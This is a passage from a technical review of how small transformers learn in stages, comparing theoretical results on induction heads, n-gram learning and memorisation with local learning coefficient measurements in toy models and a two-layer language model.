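The theorem also does not show whether training reaches these points, how long it stays at each, or in what order it visits them. Varre and colleagues therefore trained the simplified transformer on 3-grams, with five tokens, sequences of length 32 and two first-layer heads. Both heads began with uniform attention. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model predicted in-context bigrams. One head then moved to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to the 3-gram level. Before moving, this head had duplicated the other head's work, whereas in the construction it is switched off.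 Varre and colleagues note that their argument also covers such duplicates. In a separate run on 4-grams, the loss plateaus matched the losses of the unigram, bigram, 3-gram and 4-gram estimates.

At realistic weight scales, an induction circuit need not correspond to a single $k$. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show that a two-layer circuit can weight each earlier position by how well its context matches the current one. In the simplest case, a position with $m$ matching tokens gets a weight of $e^{\beta m}$, where $\beta$ is the attention scale. Suppose both preceding tokens match at one position, only one matches at ten positions, and neither matches at fifty. The full match then gets 31% of the attention with $\beta=2$ and 93% with $\beta=5$. The model therefore blends 3-gram, bigram and unigram counts, and trained transformers use this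 blend when shorter contexts are informative. D'Angelo and colleagues analyse what trained models compute and do not derive stages. Still, their result suggests that the boundaries between n-gram stages may be less sharp than Varre and colleagues' limit implies.

### Heads that begin as copies of each other

In the 3-gram experiment, two heads first learned the same thing and then separated. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, derive this behaviour for a single attention layer. Their sequences all come from one fixed process, so the model stores its statistics in the weights, as it would with corpus n-grams. The next token depends on several groups of earlier positions:

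$$x_t\sim\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} A_k\sum_{i\in I_k}\alpha_i\,x_{t-i}\Big).$$

Each $I_k$ is a group of distances, the $\alpha_i$ are weights that add up to one within a group, and the matrix $A_k$ determines how that group influences the next token. The main experiment used three groups of four positions, and the most recent four had the strongest influence.

By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The full model's predictions came close, in turn, to those of models trained with access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. This shows that the model learned which tokens to attend to and what to predict from them at the same time.

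Yüksel and colleagues replace the task in their proofs with a regression problem under squared loss, in which each group is a single position. If all heads start equal and lean towards the strongest pattern, they converge to that pattern together. In practice, heads start slightly different. If the initial difference is at most $\epsilon$, it remains below $\epsilon e^{ct}$ until time $\ln(1/\epsilon)/(2c)$, where $c$ is a constant of the problem. Making the heads ten times more alike adds only $\ln(10)/(2c)$ to the time they are guaranteed to stay together. This guaranteed time depends logarithmically on the starting point, as in the example with two weights.

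A further theorem shows that one head can then switch to learning the next strongest pattern, assuming it receives a suitable small perturbation and never returns to the old pattern. While it switches, the other heads adjust their value matrices to cancel the errors it causes. The same compensation appeared in a simplified transformer trained on the original task.

The number of stages depends on more than the architecture. When all groups were equally important, the model learned them in two stages instead of three, first one group and then the other two together. With exactly identical heads, it learned only the first pattern. With too little training data, it also stopped before learning every group. For example, a model trained on 600 sequences paid little attention to the third group even after it had begun to overfit.

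### Which layer learns first

An induction circuit needs both layers, so a theory of how it forms should predict which layer changes first. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a task that mixes corpus bigrams and in-context copying. All sequences come from the same Markov chain, which supplies the corpus bigrams, except that certain trigger tokens have a fixed successor within each sequence. A trigger might always precede "k" in one sequence and "t" in another, so the model has to find its successor in context. The model learned the corpus bigrams quickly and the induction head more slowly. Edelman and colleagues describe the order within the circuit as top-down, with the second layer learning before the first.

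Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study sequences in which each token depends on particular earlier tokens, which need not be adjacent. The first layer has to learn which earlier position matters. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, credit this work with identifying the first layer as the main difficulty in learning an induction head.

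Neither proof settles the order for ordinary training, because both rely on special algorithms that train the model in stages, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves that a more complete architecture, with feed-forward and normalisation layers, can learn a generalised induction head for n-grams. But Varre and colleagues say that this proof uses three separate training phases and starts the heads at different positions, which removes the stages they wanted to explain.

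Muşat and colleagues instead train all parts together. Their input consists of $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items, and the model has to give its label. They prove that if all weights start at zero, the weights never leave a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the size of the model. In experiments, only three of the 19 directions grew appreciably, and together they form an induction head:

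- $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved the same item.
- $\gamma$, in the output layer, turns the retrieved label into a prediction.

Training with only these three directions gave almost the same curves, and the induction head formed slightly sooner. In this reduced model, $\gamma$ provably always reaches 1/2 first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time for $\gamma$ is proportional to $N$ for large $N$, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are proportional to $N^2$.

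Weights that start at exactly zero can move here because untrained attention passes on an average, whereas with pure products they would stay at zero. That average contains the correct label with a weight proportional to $1/N$, so $\gamma$ can reduce the loss immediately, though more slowly in longer inputs. $\beta$ is useful only if a label's representation contains some information about its own item, which it does because the untrained first layer averages over everything up to that label, including the item. The item's share of this average is also proportional to $1/N$, so the gradient for $\beta$ is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have grown, $\alpha$ gets a strong gradient and grows quickly.

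The theorem assumes that the final item always comes from the last pair, that all embeddings are orthogonal, and that the loss is squared error. In simulations, the time until the complete circuit formed followed the predicted quadratic curve.

### How long the unigram plateau lasts

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculate the length of the plateau between in-context unigrams and in-context bigrams. They use Markov chains with ten states and reduce a two-layer transformer to an attention-only model with eight parameters, plus weights for relative positions. The transition depends mainly on $\delta$, the first layer's attention to the previous token, and $\beta$, the second layer's tendency to match what the first layer has retrieved.

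A simple approximation gives a loss that changes only with the product $\beta\delta$, so the unigram solution looks like the saddle at $a=b=0$. This would not explain why training always moves towards positive values, since making both negative would reduce the loss just as well. A more careful calculation finds a slight slope in each direction. Near the plateau,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N},$$

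where $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$ grows like $\ln N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains.

The slope in $\delta$ arises because, in random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the state before the current one. Attending to the previous token therefore helps a little even without the rest of the circuit. For ten states, $F_1$ is about 0.08. The slope in $\beta$ comes from states that often follow the current one. Wherever such a state occurs, the average that the untrained first layer retrieves contains slightly too many copies of the current state. This effect is proportional to $1/i$ at position $i$, and summing it over the sequence gives $H_N$.

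Because of the factor $H_N$, $\beta$ grows faster in long sequences, so the second layer again leads. The transition time should be proportional to $N/\ln N$ if the loss includes only the last prediction in each sequence, and to $2N/(\ln N)^2$ if it includes all predictions. Once $\beta$ and $\delta$ are large enough for the softmax to concentrate attention, the loss falls steeply.

Gibson and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the slope in $\delta$ but leaves the slope in $\beta$. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, while $\delta$ grew in proportion to the square of time. The predicted transition times also held in the reduced model and in a transformer without its first feed-forward block. They report that more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings have effects that the theory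 does not capture.

These predicted times grow much more slowly with $N$ than those of Muşat and colleagues. Doubling $N$ from 512 to 1,024 multiplies them by 1.8 or 1.6, but would quadruple a time proportional to $N^2$. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the item–label task, the relevant pair occurs once, so a longer input only adds distractions. In a chain with ten states, the current state recurs many times, so a longer input also adds evidence.

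### Memorised associations and in-context copying

Most of these tasks give the model nothing to memorise. Text contains both corpus statistics and in-context statistics, and learning either can interfere with learning the other.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier subspace result to a broad class of copying tasks. The paper proves that 28 directions form an invariant manifold for a two-layer model with one head per layer, so weights that start on the manifold stay on it under gradient descent on all possible data. The proof requires interchangeable tokens and fixed value matrices. In experiments, ordinary training also approaches the manifold from outside, but the theorem does not cover this.

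In the main example, each common token has a usual partner, and the model has to predict which token follows it in the current input. Four directions grow during training. Three are the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of the induction head, and the fourth, $\delta$, maps each token directly to its usual partner. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the one in the previous subsection.) $\delta$ had nearly finished growing before the other three had changed much. This fits the pattern of the small examples above, in which a single weight can start reducing the loss on its own, but a weight multiplied by others has little effect until they grow too.

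Once the memorised partners are in place, they slow the induction head down. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $f_v$ the share of common tokens whose partner differs from the usual one. Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient on the induction head shrinks to approximately

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

times its original size. With 10% rare tokens and 20% unusual partners, the factor is 0.28. The remaining 72% of the data no longer teaches the model to copy, because it already predicts those tokens correctly. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among many others, the gradient is about $b$ times as large. The theorems thus show how much the memorised solution delays copying, but that memorisation comes first is an observation.

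With three layers, three pairs of heads could form the circuit, and the initial weights determine which pair does. The pair with the largest initial weights does not always form it. In some runs, a large weight in one pair seemed to help another pair form the circuit by holding back the third.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also derives an abrupt transition from 4-gram patterns to an induction head. In other tasks, however, in-context statistics can come before simple memorised patterns. In the experiments of Gibson and colleagues, each training sequence came from one of $K$ fixed chains, so a model could either count transitions in its input or recognise the chain and recall its transition probabilities. In-context unigrams came first for nearly every $K$. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model then memorised them and never formed an induction head. With more, it formed an induction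 head and could still switch to memorised chains later. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated from how the delay before memorisation grows with $K$ to estimate that memorisation stops being possible at about 7,000 chains.

Near the threshold of 94, the outcome depends on the random seed. Among 64 runs with different seeds, some formed the induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race in which the circuit that predicts better at first receives more of the gradient. In support of this explanation, slowing the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold.

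Musat and colleagues' model has to memorise only one partner per token, whereas Gibson and colleagues' model has to store whole chains and identify which one is present. Whether memorised statistics are learned before in-context ones therefore depends on how hard the memorised ones are to store and retrieve. Corpus bigrams are easy because they require only the current token.

### A jump in the amount of data

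Lavie and colleagues study a single attention layer that has to copy the previous token, the task of the first layer in an induction circuit. Instead of following training over time, they calculate which attention pattern is most probable in the Bayesian posterior after $P$ training sequences. They write the pattern as a mixture,

$$G=c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L}+c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L},$$

where $L$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones that attends to all positions equally, and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The posterior over millions of weights then reduces to a function of $c_1$ and $c_G$.

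For softmax attention, this function has two optima, one with nearly uniform attention and one with copying. As $P$ increases, the copying optimum improves until it overtakes the other, and the most probable pattern jumps to copying. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. With five tokens and sequences of length 25, the jump occurs at about 300 training sequences. For long sequences, the number of training sequences required grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$.

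The theory predicts a different course for linear attention, which omits the softmax. The model first ignores its context, then begins to attend to all positions equally at about 23 sequences. At around 300 to 400 sequences, it shifts gradually towards copying. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser matched both predictions closely. All softmax runs reached the best solution, but some linear attention runs ended in a worse one, and Lavie and colleagues do not show those.

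The softmax is therefore enough to make a gradual change sudden, at least in this task. But the result concerns how fully trained models change with the amount of training data, not with the number of training steps.

Lavie and colleagues compare their two stages with an earlier theorem by Muşat and colleagues, which they describe as giving times of order $L$ and $L^2$. The theorem uses the number of pairs $N$ in place of $L$. Lavie and colleagues call its model a simplified linear transformer, but the model's attention uses softmax. The comparison is also loose in what the times measure. The time of order $N$ is how long the output weight takes to learn to use an average of the whole input, and the time of order $N^2$ is how long both layers of a complete induction circuit take to form. In both results, the model uses an average of its context before it attends to the right position. As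 Lavie and colleagues note, such timescales cannot distinguish a true jump from a fast but continuous change.

### The predictions side by side

The following table lists the order, sharpness and timing of the stages in each model. "Observed" marks an order that was found in experiments but not derived.

| Source | Statistics learned | Order | Sharpness | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | In-context | Uniform, unigrams, bigrams (observed); second layer before first | Long plateau, then a sudden drop (observed) | Two gradient steps in the minimal model |
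| Varre and colleagues | In-context | Shorter n-grams before longer ones (observed) | Gradient vanishes at each n-gram solution for long inputs and large weights | No prediction |
| Bietti and colleagues | Corpus and in-context | Corpus bigrams before copying (observed); second layer before first | Separate stages (observed) | Three gradient steps with a special algorithm |
| Nichani and colleagues | In-context | Set by the training algorithm | No prediction | No prediction for ordinary training |
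| Yüksel and colleagues | Corpus | Most important earlier positions first | Clearer stages when importance differs more (observed) | Heads stay together longer if they start more alike |
| Muşat and colleagues (2025) | In-context | Output layer, second layer, first layer | Loss drops as the circuit forms (observed) | $N$ for the output layer, $N^2$ for both attention layers |
| Gibson and colleagues | In-context, or memorised chains | Unigrams, then bigrams if there are enough chains | Abrupt | $N/\ln N$ or $2N/(\ln N)^2$ |
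| Musat and colleagues (2026) | Memorised pairs and in-context | Memorised pairs before copying (observed) | No prediction | Longer delay with fewer rare tokens and fewer unusual partners |
| Lavie and colleagues | Copying of the previous token | Uniform attention before copying | Jump with softmax, gradual with linear attention | About $L\ln^2 L$ training sequences with softmax; no prediction in steps |

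## Small systems where the stages can be both calculated and measured

For the two-layer language model, nobody knows the true LLC at any checkpoint or which solutions training should pass through. Some smaller systems are simple enough that researchers can calculate one or both of these. They have worked out the exact LLC of several solutions in one tiny network. For transformers trained on regression problems, they know the best possible predictions, but not the LLC of a network that makes them.

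### Polygons in a tiny network

Chen and colleagues studied a toy model of superposition, in which a network has to store more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

The matrix $W$ has two rows and six columns, $b$ contains six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only one of the six numbers in each input differs from zero. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one of the six input positions. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that certain regular polygons of arrows are critical points:

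- In the 5-gon, five arrows form a regular pentagon, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth position.
- The 5⁺-gon has the same pentagon, but the network outputs 1/12 for the sixth position, which is the average value there.
- In the 6-gon, all six arrows form a regular hexagon.

The LLC of each of these is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so the LLC is 17/2. At the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary a little without changing the loss, so the LLC is 14/2. At the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow must have length zero and its bias must be exactly 1/12, so the LLC is 17/2 again.

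| Solution | Loss | Calculated LLC | Estimated LLC | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.6 |

The estimates are 6% to 17% too high, and two of them exceed 9, the largest value possible with 18 parameters. They separate the 5-gon from the other two, but they also differ by 0.9 for two solutions with the same LLC.

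Even this accuracy required careful tuning. Chen and colleagues grouped solutions with similar losses, chose a separate SGLD step size for each group from a hundredfold range, and discarded chains that escaped to a lower loss. When they used one setting for all solutions, the estimates for the most degenerate ones were negative, although their order was still right. Such tuning is impossible when tracking the coefficient over training, because nobody knows in advance which solution the network will visit.

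### Jumps in the posterior and in training

The exact values also give a numerical prediction for Bayesian learning. By the free energy formula, the posterior should switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon when

$$0.02055\,n=1.5\ln n+2.75.$$

The left side is the 5-gon's penalty for its higher loss. The right side contains the 6-gon's penalties for its higher LLC and for its longer arrows, which the prior makes less probable. The solution is 601 examples. It would be about 445 without the prior, so the LLC and the loss alone do not determine the timing. Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior with a standard method that does not use LLC estimates, and the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

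The paper's likelihood contains a factor of one half that the loss omits. Including the factor in the loss would halve the loss gap and move the prediction to about 1,300 examples, so the match holds only if the sampler also omitted the factor.

In gradient training, the loss levelled off at values that matched the calculated critical points, and the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues encouraged such transitions by starting the network close to a 4-gon, a solution with a high loss. Their appendix shows seven runs with a transition, taken from 30 random seeds. Elliott and colleagues later found the same pattern of falling loss and rising LLC, which they call opposing staircases, in an agent trained to reach a goal in a grid.

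Only one of the transitions observed in training, from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, has an exact LLC at both ends. The estimated LLC rose in that transition, as the calculation predicts. But the jump from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which occurred in the posterior as predicted, never appeared in training. According to the published values, the posterior should also switch from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon at about 1,600 examples, but the networks made this transition on a fixed set of 1,000. More training steps are therefore not equivalent to more data, even in a system where the theory correctly predicts the direction of the change in the LLC.

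### The five stages of the regression transformer

The second model that Hoogland and colleagues trained has about 50,000 parameters and performs linear regression in context. Each input is a series of pairs $(x_k,y_k)$ with

$$y_k=t\cdot x_k+\text{noise}.$$

The hidden vector $t$, called the task, is fixed within each input and drawn anew for the next. The model has to predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs. Tasks are equally likely to point in any direction, so the best prediction without the earlier pairs is always zero. The best way to use those pairs is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

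| Stage | End step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions shrink towards zero |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalisation weights near zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

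The model comes closest to always predicting zero slightly after LR1 ends, when its average squared prediction is below the noise variance of 0.125. The LLC boundary therefore falls almost exactly where the model reaches a solution we can derive without looking at the model.

Hoogland and colleagues also tested the interpretation of LR1 by training models on fixed sets of tasks. The average task in each set is not exactly zero, and the best prediction without context uses that average. Every model came closer to this prediction than to zero, so the early solution does depend on the data in the way the calculation requires. These models had a different learning rate and accidentally lacked one matrix, but neither difference obviously makes this result more likely.

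The later boundaries are harder to check. During LR2, the model at first gets worse at using late examples while it improves on early ones. At about step 23,000, the benefit from late examples stops growing. The LLC has no plateau at that point, so a real change in what the model learns doesn't always produce a boundary. In LR5, the LLC rises by 3.56, which is less than 4.2, the average standard deviation between estimates made with different random seeds, and nobody has found a matching change in the model. Still, all five stages appeared in each of five training runs.

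No one has calculated the LLC of the zero prediction or of ridge regression in this transformer, so the sizes of the LLC changes remain untested. The agreement concerns only when the model reaches a known solution.

### Why the LLC might fall in LR3 and LR4

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the LLC falls because layer-normalisation weights collapse. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each component by a learned weight. In the final layer normalisation, many of these weights go to zero during LR3 and LR4, and the unembedding weights shrink with them. The model's prediction then depends on a few components, and weights that affect only the others no longer matter.

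A small calculation shows when this works. Let one normalisation weight $g$ multiply $k$ other weights $v_1,\dots,v_k$, and let the loss be

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(g\,v_j-p_j)^2 .$$

If the targets $p_j$ are not all zero, the loss fixes $k$ products and the LLC is $k/2$. If all the targets are zero and $g$ has collapsed to zero, the $v_j$ can take any values near their current ones, so the collapse lowers the LLC by $(k-1)/2$, to $1/2$.

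In the unembedding, only one output matters, so $k$ is 1 and this mechanism does not lower the LLC. The fall would have to come from earlier weights that write to the ignored components, or from earlier normalisation layers, where one weight scales a whole column of a matrix. The timing somewhat supports this explanation, because the collapse spreads to earlier layers mainly in LR4, when the LLC falls most. A fall of 44.1 would require the equivalent of about 88 ordinary weights to become irrelevant, which is a small number for a model of this size.

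Hoogland and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture, with good reason. The true LLC falls only if weights lose their effect completely, but those in the intermediate layers become small without coming very close to zero. The estimate could still fall while the true LLC stayed the same, because with the settings for this model, directions whose curvature is well below 0.2 contribute almost nothing to it. Several other parts of the model also collapse. The embedding loses most of one dimension, the positional embedding shrinks to fewer dimensions, and some attention heads begin to attend to fixed positions whatever the input. Some of these changes begin in LR2, while the LLC is still rising. Training the model again with its normalisation weights frozen would show whether the fall depends on them.

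### From ridge regression to memorised tasks

The regression problem has two known solutions if the training data contain only $M$ different tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used this to study a model that changes from one to the other. Ridge regression ignores the list of tasks and estimates

$$\hat t=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

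from the earlier pairs, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. It works for any task. The alternative is to memorise the $M$ tasks and average them, giving each task the weight

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

so that tasks that fit the earlier pairs count most. This method has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks for every finite $M$, but it fails on new ones.

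Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on eight-dimensional tasks, with values of $M$ from 1 to 32,768 and with an unlimited supply of tasks. They measured the loss on new tasks, which falls when a model approaches ridge regression and rises when it begins to rely on memorised tasks.

| Number of tasks $M$ | Solution at the end of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
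|---|---|---|
| 8 | Memorised tasks, after a partial approach to ridge | 1,860 |
| 16 | Memorised tasks, after ridge | 2,570 |
| 32 | Memorised tasks, after ridge | 3,180 |
| 64 | Memorised tasks, after ridge | 9,200 |
| 128 | Memorised tasks, after ridge | 14,700 |
| 256 | Between the two | 29,700 |
| 512 | Ridge | 34,400 |

For $M$ from 16 to 128, the models clearly approached ridge and then moved away from it. For $M=362$ and above, they reached ridge and stayed there. A joint principal component analysis of all the runs also showed the temporary approach, but the researchers trust this result only because the loss on new tasks confirms it.

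They explain the pattern by a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes during training. With few tasks, memorising gives a lower loss and a lower LLC, so models should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, memorising still gives a lower loss but has a higher LLC, so models should learn ridge first. With many tasks, the two solutions have nearly equal loss and memorising is much more complex, so models should stay at ridge for a long time.

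The LLC estimates at the end of training partly support this explanation. The LLC of the memorising models rises with $M$ and passes that of the ridge models at about the values of $M$ where the detour begins. Above $M=32$, however, it stops rising, although under this explanation memorising should become more complex with every added task. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained models may only partly carry out the memorising method. The LLC curves over training also give mixed support. For some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the LLC jumps at about the time the model leaves ridge, as expected. For larger intermediate values, the jump is weak or absent, perhaps because a general fall in the LLC late in training, like that in LR3 and LR4, hides it.

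The theory also predicts that every model should eventually leave the ridge solution, since memorising always has the lower loss. Models trained on many tasks do not leave it. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and reduced ability to change late in training as possible reasons, but reach no conclusion.

The timing does not fit the free energy formula, taken literally, either. With $M=128$, the model turned away from ridge after about 15 million sequences. After four examples, ridge regression still has little information about half of the eight dimensions, whereas a model that knows the 128 tasks can usually identify the right one. The average loss gap is therefore probably well above 0.1. Even with a gap of 0.1, the formula predicts a switch at 15 million sequences only if the LLCs differ by about 90,000. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for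 qualitative predictions, which their results support.

### Grokking and the opposite change

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives LLC formulas for a two-layer network that learns addition modulo a prime $p$. The network squares the output of each hidden neuron, which makes the calculation possible. With $K$ neurons, $2p$ inputs and $p$ outputs, the generic formula is

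$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2},$$

as long as $K$ is not too large. Each neuron has $3p$ weights, and one direction among them is free because larger input weights can be offset by smaller output weights. For $p=23$ and $K=100$, the LLC is 3,400, compared with 3,450 for a network of the same size without any degeneracy. A generic solution is thus hardly degenerate at all.

The differences that matter for grokking come from special solutions. The paper argues that if a solution uses fewer distinct neurons, that smaller number should replace $K$ in the formula. This probably underestimates the LLC, because unused neurons can still add to it. For one unused neuron with a single input weight $w$ and output weight $v$, the loss is $v^2w^4$, which has an LLC of 1/4 rather than zero.

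The paper derives separate formulas for the early period, when the hidden neurons hardly change, and for the final solution. It varies $p$ and $K$ to compare the second formula with measurements. It also reports that LLC curves over training follow the onset of generalisation and vary with how severe the grokking is. A curve that changes when generalisation begins is useful evidence, though weaker than a match between calculated and estimated values at both solutions.

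Grokking networks move from a complex memorised solution to a simpler general one, while the transformers of Carroll and colleagues move in the opposite direction. The free energy formula allows both. In grokking, the two solutions fit the training data about equally well, so the formula favours the one with the lower LLC. In the transformers' regression problem, the memorised solution fits better, which can outweigh its higher LLC. The paper on grokking separates this preference from the question of when gradient training moves between solutions, which the LLC does not predict.

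### Linear networks and stages without a change in the LLC

Deep linear networks should allow the most complete test, because mathematicians have exact results for their LLCs and, under suitable assumptions, for their training paths. But Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the estimator at constructed minima rather than along a training run.

The example with two products of weights, $ab$ with target 1 and $cd$ with target 1/2, suggests that the LLC can stay the same when a network goes through a clear stage. On the plateau between the two drops in loss, $ab$ is 1 while $c$ and $d$ are near zero. This is a saddle point, so it has no LLC, but one can follow Chen and Murfet's idea and use a simplified loss that leaves out the pattern the network has yet to learn. The second term of the loss is then $\tfrac12(cd)^2$, which has an LLC of 1/2. After the second drop, the term is $\tfrac12(\tfrac12-cd)^2$,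 which also has an LLC of 1/2.

Only the multiplicity changes, from 2 to 1. An LLC estimate would probably still rise a little, because the logarithm in the volume law enlarges the low-loss region before the drop. With larger matrices, the LLC itself can change. For a product of two 2-by-2 matrices, it rises from 3/2 to 2 when the network learns the first pattern and stays at 2 when it learns the second, so an exact LLC curve would show only the first stage.

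### From small systems to language models

These results make it more plausible that the language model's LLC curve responds to real changes. The estimate moves in the right direction between known solutions, and the boundary after LR1 coincides with a calculable solution. This supports interpreting the end of LM1, when the language model is closest to corpus bigrams, in the same way. The results give less support to the later language-model boundaries because no comparable calculation exists for them.

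Precision is a greater problem in the language model than in the toy model of superposition. The toy model has only 18 parameters, yet estimates with individually tuned settings were wrong by up to 1.4. The dip that defines LM3 is 1.57, measured in a model with more than three million parameters using one setting for all checkpoints. Errors may largely cancel between neighbouring checkpoints, but the toy model results don't show that they do. The toy model's training also pauses at critical points, with visible plateaus in the loss, whereas the language model's loss keeps falling.

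The regression transformer's LLC fell while parts of the network stopped mattering, and the model gained no new ability that would explain the fall. The language model has only 768 layer-normalisation weights, so it would be easy to plot them between steps 6,500 and 8,500 and check whether something similar happens in LM3.

Carroll and colleagues' results also limit how far one can generalise from a single sequence of stages. When they changed only the number of tasks in the data, the same architecture either reached one solution directly, reached it after passing through another, or stayed at that other solution. The order of LM1 to LM5 may also depend on the training text, which was of the same type in all five runs.

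## How the measured stages compare with the predicted ones

Nobody has derived the training path of the two-layer language model itself, so this section can only compare its measured stages with predictions for simpler models and tasks. It compares them on five points: what the model learns, in what order, how abruptly, how its complexity changes, and when each stage occurs. Based on the evidence, it rates each point as a match, a partial match, a mismatch or untested.

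### What the stages contain

At the end of LM1, the language model's predictions are closest to the corpus bigrams. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes the best-known theoretical stages, which also include a bigram stage, but its bigrams are in-context bigrams, which require an induction head. A stage like LM1 could not occur in that paper's task. Each sequence comes from a new Markov chain with random transition probabilities, and averaged over all chains, every transition is equally likely. A model that had learned the corpus bigrams perfectly would therefore give every token the same probability, as an untrained model does. LM1 does not confirm the theory's bigram stage, which corresponds to LM4 in the language model.

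Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive a true counterpart to LM1. They study attention-only transformers that learn to predict the next token in natural text. The weights start close to zero, and training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. After $s$ steps, the output matrix $W_O$, and the value matrix $V$ and query-key matrix $W$ of each layer, are approximately

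$$W_O\approx s\eta\,\bar B,\qquad V\approx\frac{(s\eta)^2}{2}\,\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top},\qquad W\approx\frac{(s\eta)^4}{8}\,\bar Q .$$

The matrix $\bar B$ contains the corpus bigrams. Its entry for token $i$ followed by token $j$ is $P(i)\,(P(j\mid i)-1/|\mathcal V|)$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. $\bar\Phi$ describes which tokens tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text, and $\bar Q$ combines the two.

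Early in training $s\eta$ is small, so the first power is much larger than the second and fourth. When $s\eta$ is 0.01, the three coefficients are 0.01, 0.00005 and about 0.000000001. The output matrix therefore takes on the form of the corpus bigrams before the attention patterns change much. The weights for relative position also grow with the fourth power. This is consistent with the language model, where removing the positional embedding makes no noticeable difference until the end of LM1.

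The theorem covers only the beginning of training. For two layers, sequences of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, it holds for 19 steps, whereas LM1 lasts 900 steps. After 19 steps, no entry of the output matrix exceeds about 0.02, so the model still gives all tokens almost the same probability. The language model also used AdamW, which takes much larger steps than plain gradient descent when gradients are small. The theorem explains why corpus bigrams come first, but not why the model gets within 0.3 nats of them or why the LLC then levels off. However, Im and colleagues report that trained weights continue to resemble their formulas after the early period.

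The table gives the closest prediction for the content of each stage.

| Stage | What the language model learns | Closest prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | Corpus bigrams | The output matrix first takes the form of corpus bigrams (Im and colleagues) | Match |
| LM2 | Common n-grams and skip n-grams | Heads learn the most informative earlier positions first (Yüksel and colleagues) | Partial match |
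| LM3 | Previous-token heads | Attention to the previous token replaces uniform attention (Lavie and colleagues) | Partial match |
| LM4 | Induction heads | In-context bigrams replace in-context unigrams (*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*) | Match |
| LM5 | No clear change | None | Untested |

LM2 matches the theory only partly. The theory predicts a separate stage for each group of positions when some groups are more informative than others, but in the language model the scores for 3-grams and 4-grams both rise within LM2, and the LLC shows no boundary between them. For LM3, the theory assumes that copying is the explicit task and that tokens are independent and equally frequent. Lavie and colleagues leave the extension to natural text for future work.

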